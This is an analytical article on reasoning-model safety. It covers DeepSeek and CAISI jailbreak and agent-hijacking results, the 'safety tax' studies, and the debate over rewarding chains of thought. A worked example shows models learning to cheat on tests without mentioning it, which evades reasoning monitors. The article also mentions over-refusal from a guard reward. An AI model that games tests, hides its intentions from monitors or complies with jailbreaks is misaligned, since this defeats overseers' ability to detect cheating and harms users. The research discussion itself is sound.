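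DeepSeek also wrote its own test of 1,120 questions, with 20 in Chinese and 20 in English for each of 28 categories. GPT-4o judged whether each response was safe, unsafe or a bare refusal. To test resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, DeepSeek combined the questions with instructions from a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates. The table gives percentages of responses.

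| Model | Unsafe, direct question | Refused, direct question | Unsafe, jailbreak | Refused, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
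| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |

DeepSeek concludes that R1's inherent safety is "generally at a moderate level", comparable to GPT-4o's, and that the filter raises it to a superior standard. This conclusion is fair for direct questions, though it may slightly understate R1's relative safety, because the other companies' figures include any filters they run. It also holds across languages. On a version of the test in 50 languages, unfiltered R1 earned 74.2% of the possible points and GPT-4o 75.2%. It does not hold for jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe responses nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. Almost all the protection in that test came from the filter, mostly through refusals.

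R1 was about as safe as DeepSeek-V3 on questions about discrimination (19.7% unsafe against 20.3%) but much less safe on illegal activity (28.9% against 17.3%) and harm to people (32.5% against 17.5%). DeepSeek says R1 handled illegal activity exceptionally well, but this is true only with the filter on. DeepSeek is more candid in its ethics statement, where it warns that better reasoning can make the plans in a jailbroken response more workable.

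### An outside test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, gives its main safety results for R1-0528, an updated R1 that CAISI found to be the most secure of the three. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested models as agents that carry out tasks with tools. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

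Politics is unlikely to explain CAISI's 94% result, even though the announcement is openly partisan and includes the Commerce Secretary's declaration that "American AI dominates". DeepSeek's own figure for the original R1 is close, at 85.9%, although the prompts and the model version differ.

The size of the gap is less certain. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from local weights, which would leave out DeepSeek's filter. CAISI can't have done the same with GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights are not public, so some of the American results may reflect protections outside the model.

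OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss also reason at length but were harder to jailbreak in this comparison, so long reasoning doesn't by itself explain R1's weakness. Not all Chinese open models share that weakness to the same degree. In 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI, appeared potentially more robust to jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

### Whether reasoning and safety training undo each other

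Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested both directions of interference. They started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen's 32-billion-parameter chat model on long chains of thought, and gave it five passes of SFT on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. In the DirectRefusal dataset, every response has the same short piece of thinking followed by a refusal, while the responses in the SafeChain dataset reason at length. The accuracy column averages AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500, and the harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

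| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then SFT on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SFT on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training raised the harmful score from 16.7 to 60.4, and safety training lowered it again at a cost in accuracy that Huang and colleagues call the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax formally. If $J_r(\theta_0)$ is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and $J_r(\theta)$ its performance afterwards, the tax is

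$$T(\theta) = \max\big(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\big).$$

Safety training on SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's accuracy by 7.1 points. Training on DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.9 points, leaving the model less accurate than it was before its reasoning training.

The DirectRefusal result is probably due more to the data than to safety. All 1,000 examples contain the same brief thinking, and the training included no mathematics or science examples with longer thinking. The model may have learned to stop thinking early, which could greatly reduce its accuracy, as the gap between Qwen3-32B's AIME scores in thinking and non-thinking modes shows. Measuring how long the retrained model thinks about a mathematics problem would test this explanation.

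The harmful score also counts mild rudeness together with real danger. For example, one of the harmful questions that Huang and colleagues print asks for a Spanish swear word.

Two other reasoning models of the same size, also built on Qwen models, showed a similar pattern, with some exceptions. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by only 1.0 point. Huang and colleagues suggest the drop was small because an R1 model had written the SafeChain responses, so they resembled what the distilled model would have written. SafeChain also made that model only slightly safer, lowering its harmful score from 50.7 to 42.1. For the third model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered accuracy by 8.1 points and brought no safety benefit.

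Huang and colleagues present their experiment as a simplified version of how DeepSeek made R1, but R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had no safety training, rather than from a chat model as they describe. The finding that reasoning training erodes earlier safety training therefore applies better to models such as Magistral Medium, which Mistral built on a finished chat model, than to R1. R1 may be less safe than DeepSeek-V3 because it got less safety training, or because long reasoning gives a model more chances to produce a justification for complying with harmful requests.

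R1's safety training was also RL, and it followed more reasoning practice in the same stage. R1's AIME score rose by 1.7 points over that stage, so the formula gives a safety tax of zero on AIME. But the formula would miss a loss from safety training if the extra reasoning practice had made up for it. Qwen3's small losses in mathematics and coding during its last stage can't count as a safety tax, because the Qwen Team lists no safety task for that stage.

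The best evidence that safety training need not weaken reasoning comes from the later RL on Qwen3-4B. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, even the guard-only reward, which made the model refuse so much, had no noticeable effect on AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench or GPQA. The win rate on Arena-Hard, where a refusal can't earn the judge's preference, fell slightly. This fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that RL disturbs existing abilities less than SFT does. However, this is evidence from only one small model, and the company that made the method also tested it.

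Other researchers still treat the tax as real. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a sacrifice that training on safety data "inevitably" brings, and notes that a slight tax remained in earlier work after researchers had tried to remove it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites one study that found the same loss of safety in models that also handle images, and another in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better balance. It also describes attempts to reduce the tax, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the model learns to refuse. These methods would not have to work perfectly to refute the claim that the tax is inevitable, and the Qwen3-4B result already counts against that claim.

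*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, tested 32 finished models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The three safest were all reasoning models: two sizes of gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. The paper attributes their safety to their ability to reason and reflect, but it also finds that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety. The ranking shows that a model can reason at length and still be hard to misuse, but it can't show that reasoning made the top three safe, because models from different companies differ in their safety data as well as in whether they reason.

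### The case for leaving the chain of thought unrewarded

Unlike DeepSeek, OpenAI tries to keep the chain of thought out of the reward for the sake of *monitorability*, which it defines as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor is usually another model that reads what the agent writes. In an early experiment on programming tasks, OpenAI gave a monitor the chain of thought, actions and final output of a model that was supposed to make a set of tests pass. The monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests instead of solving the problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states the principle that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat than when it leaves it out.

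GRPO's advantage calculation shows how a reward could remove that evidence. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task with weak tests. In eight attempts it is honest and fails, in four it cheats and says so in its reasoning, and in four it cheats without saying so. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, all eight cheating attempts get an advantage of +1 and the honest ones get −1. This trains the model to cheat, but a monitor that reads the reasoning can still catch half of the cheating.

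If a grader also reads the reasoning and gives zero to any attempt whose reasoning mentions cheating, the four silent cheats get an advantage of +1.73, and the other twelve attempts, honest or not, get −0.58. The model learns to cheat without mentioning it, and the grader reports fewer and fewer problems.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports the guidelines for RL training that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026. One is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. Another is that developers should penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. A grader can penalize these attempts based on what the model did. In the example, this would lower the reward for all eight cheats, provided the grader can detect them without reading the reasoning.

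Developers have found this rule hard to keep. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally shown chains of thought to graders while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure on the chain of thought would do damage. An outside reviewer mostly agreed in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Anthropic made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

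These accidents are the closest thing to an experiment on leading models, and they suggest that limited grading of the reasoning does little visible harm. They are weak evidence about deliberate grading, because a grader that happens to see the reasoning may give it little weight, whereas DeepSeek trained R1's safety model on labels for whole responses, including the reasoning.

### The case for rewarding or teaching safe reasoning

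The opposing view is that a developer who cares how a model behaves should also train how it thinks, because the answer comes from the reasoning. In deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI itself, a model learns to recall a written safety policy and apply it in its chain of thought before answering. Such a model might work out from the policy how to handle a request unlike any in its training data, while a model that had only learned which requests to refuse would have to guess.

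The results for SafeChain and DirectRefusal partly support this view. Teaching s1.1-32B to reason about safety preserved far more of its accuracy than teaching it a fixed refusal, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the test questions, compared with 0.8% after refusal training. *SAVeR$^2$* aims for both accuracy and safety. It fine-tunes a model to write safety-aware reasoning, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally applies RL with several verifiable rewards.

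Leaving the reasoning unrewarded also doesn't guarantee that it will be readable. In DeepSeek's test without a language reward, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning, so a developer who wants a readable chain of thought may have to reward readability. R1's chain of thought is subject to both a language reward and a safety reward. The safety reward is riskier because it gives the model a reason to hide a plan. Hiding a plan wouldn't increase the language reward, which depends on the share of English words in the reasoning.

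The two sides disagree less about SFT. A developer can use SFT to show a model examples of careful reasoning about safety, then leave the chain of thought ungraded during RL. The model may learn to imitate the style of those examples without reasoning carefully. But SFT avoids the main danger of RL on the reasoning, which gives the model thousands of chances to find ways to satisfy a grader by exploiting what it misses.

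DeepSeek also had a reason, which OpenAI lacks, to reward safe reasoning. Anyone who runs R1 on their own computer can read its reasoning as well as its answer, so harmful text in either reaches the user. A company that keeps its weights private can show users only the answer and still let its monitors read the raw chain of thought. On HarmBench, hiding R1's reasoning raised its unfiltered safety score by 23 points without any training.
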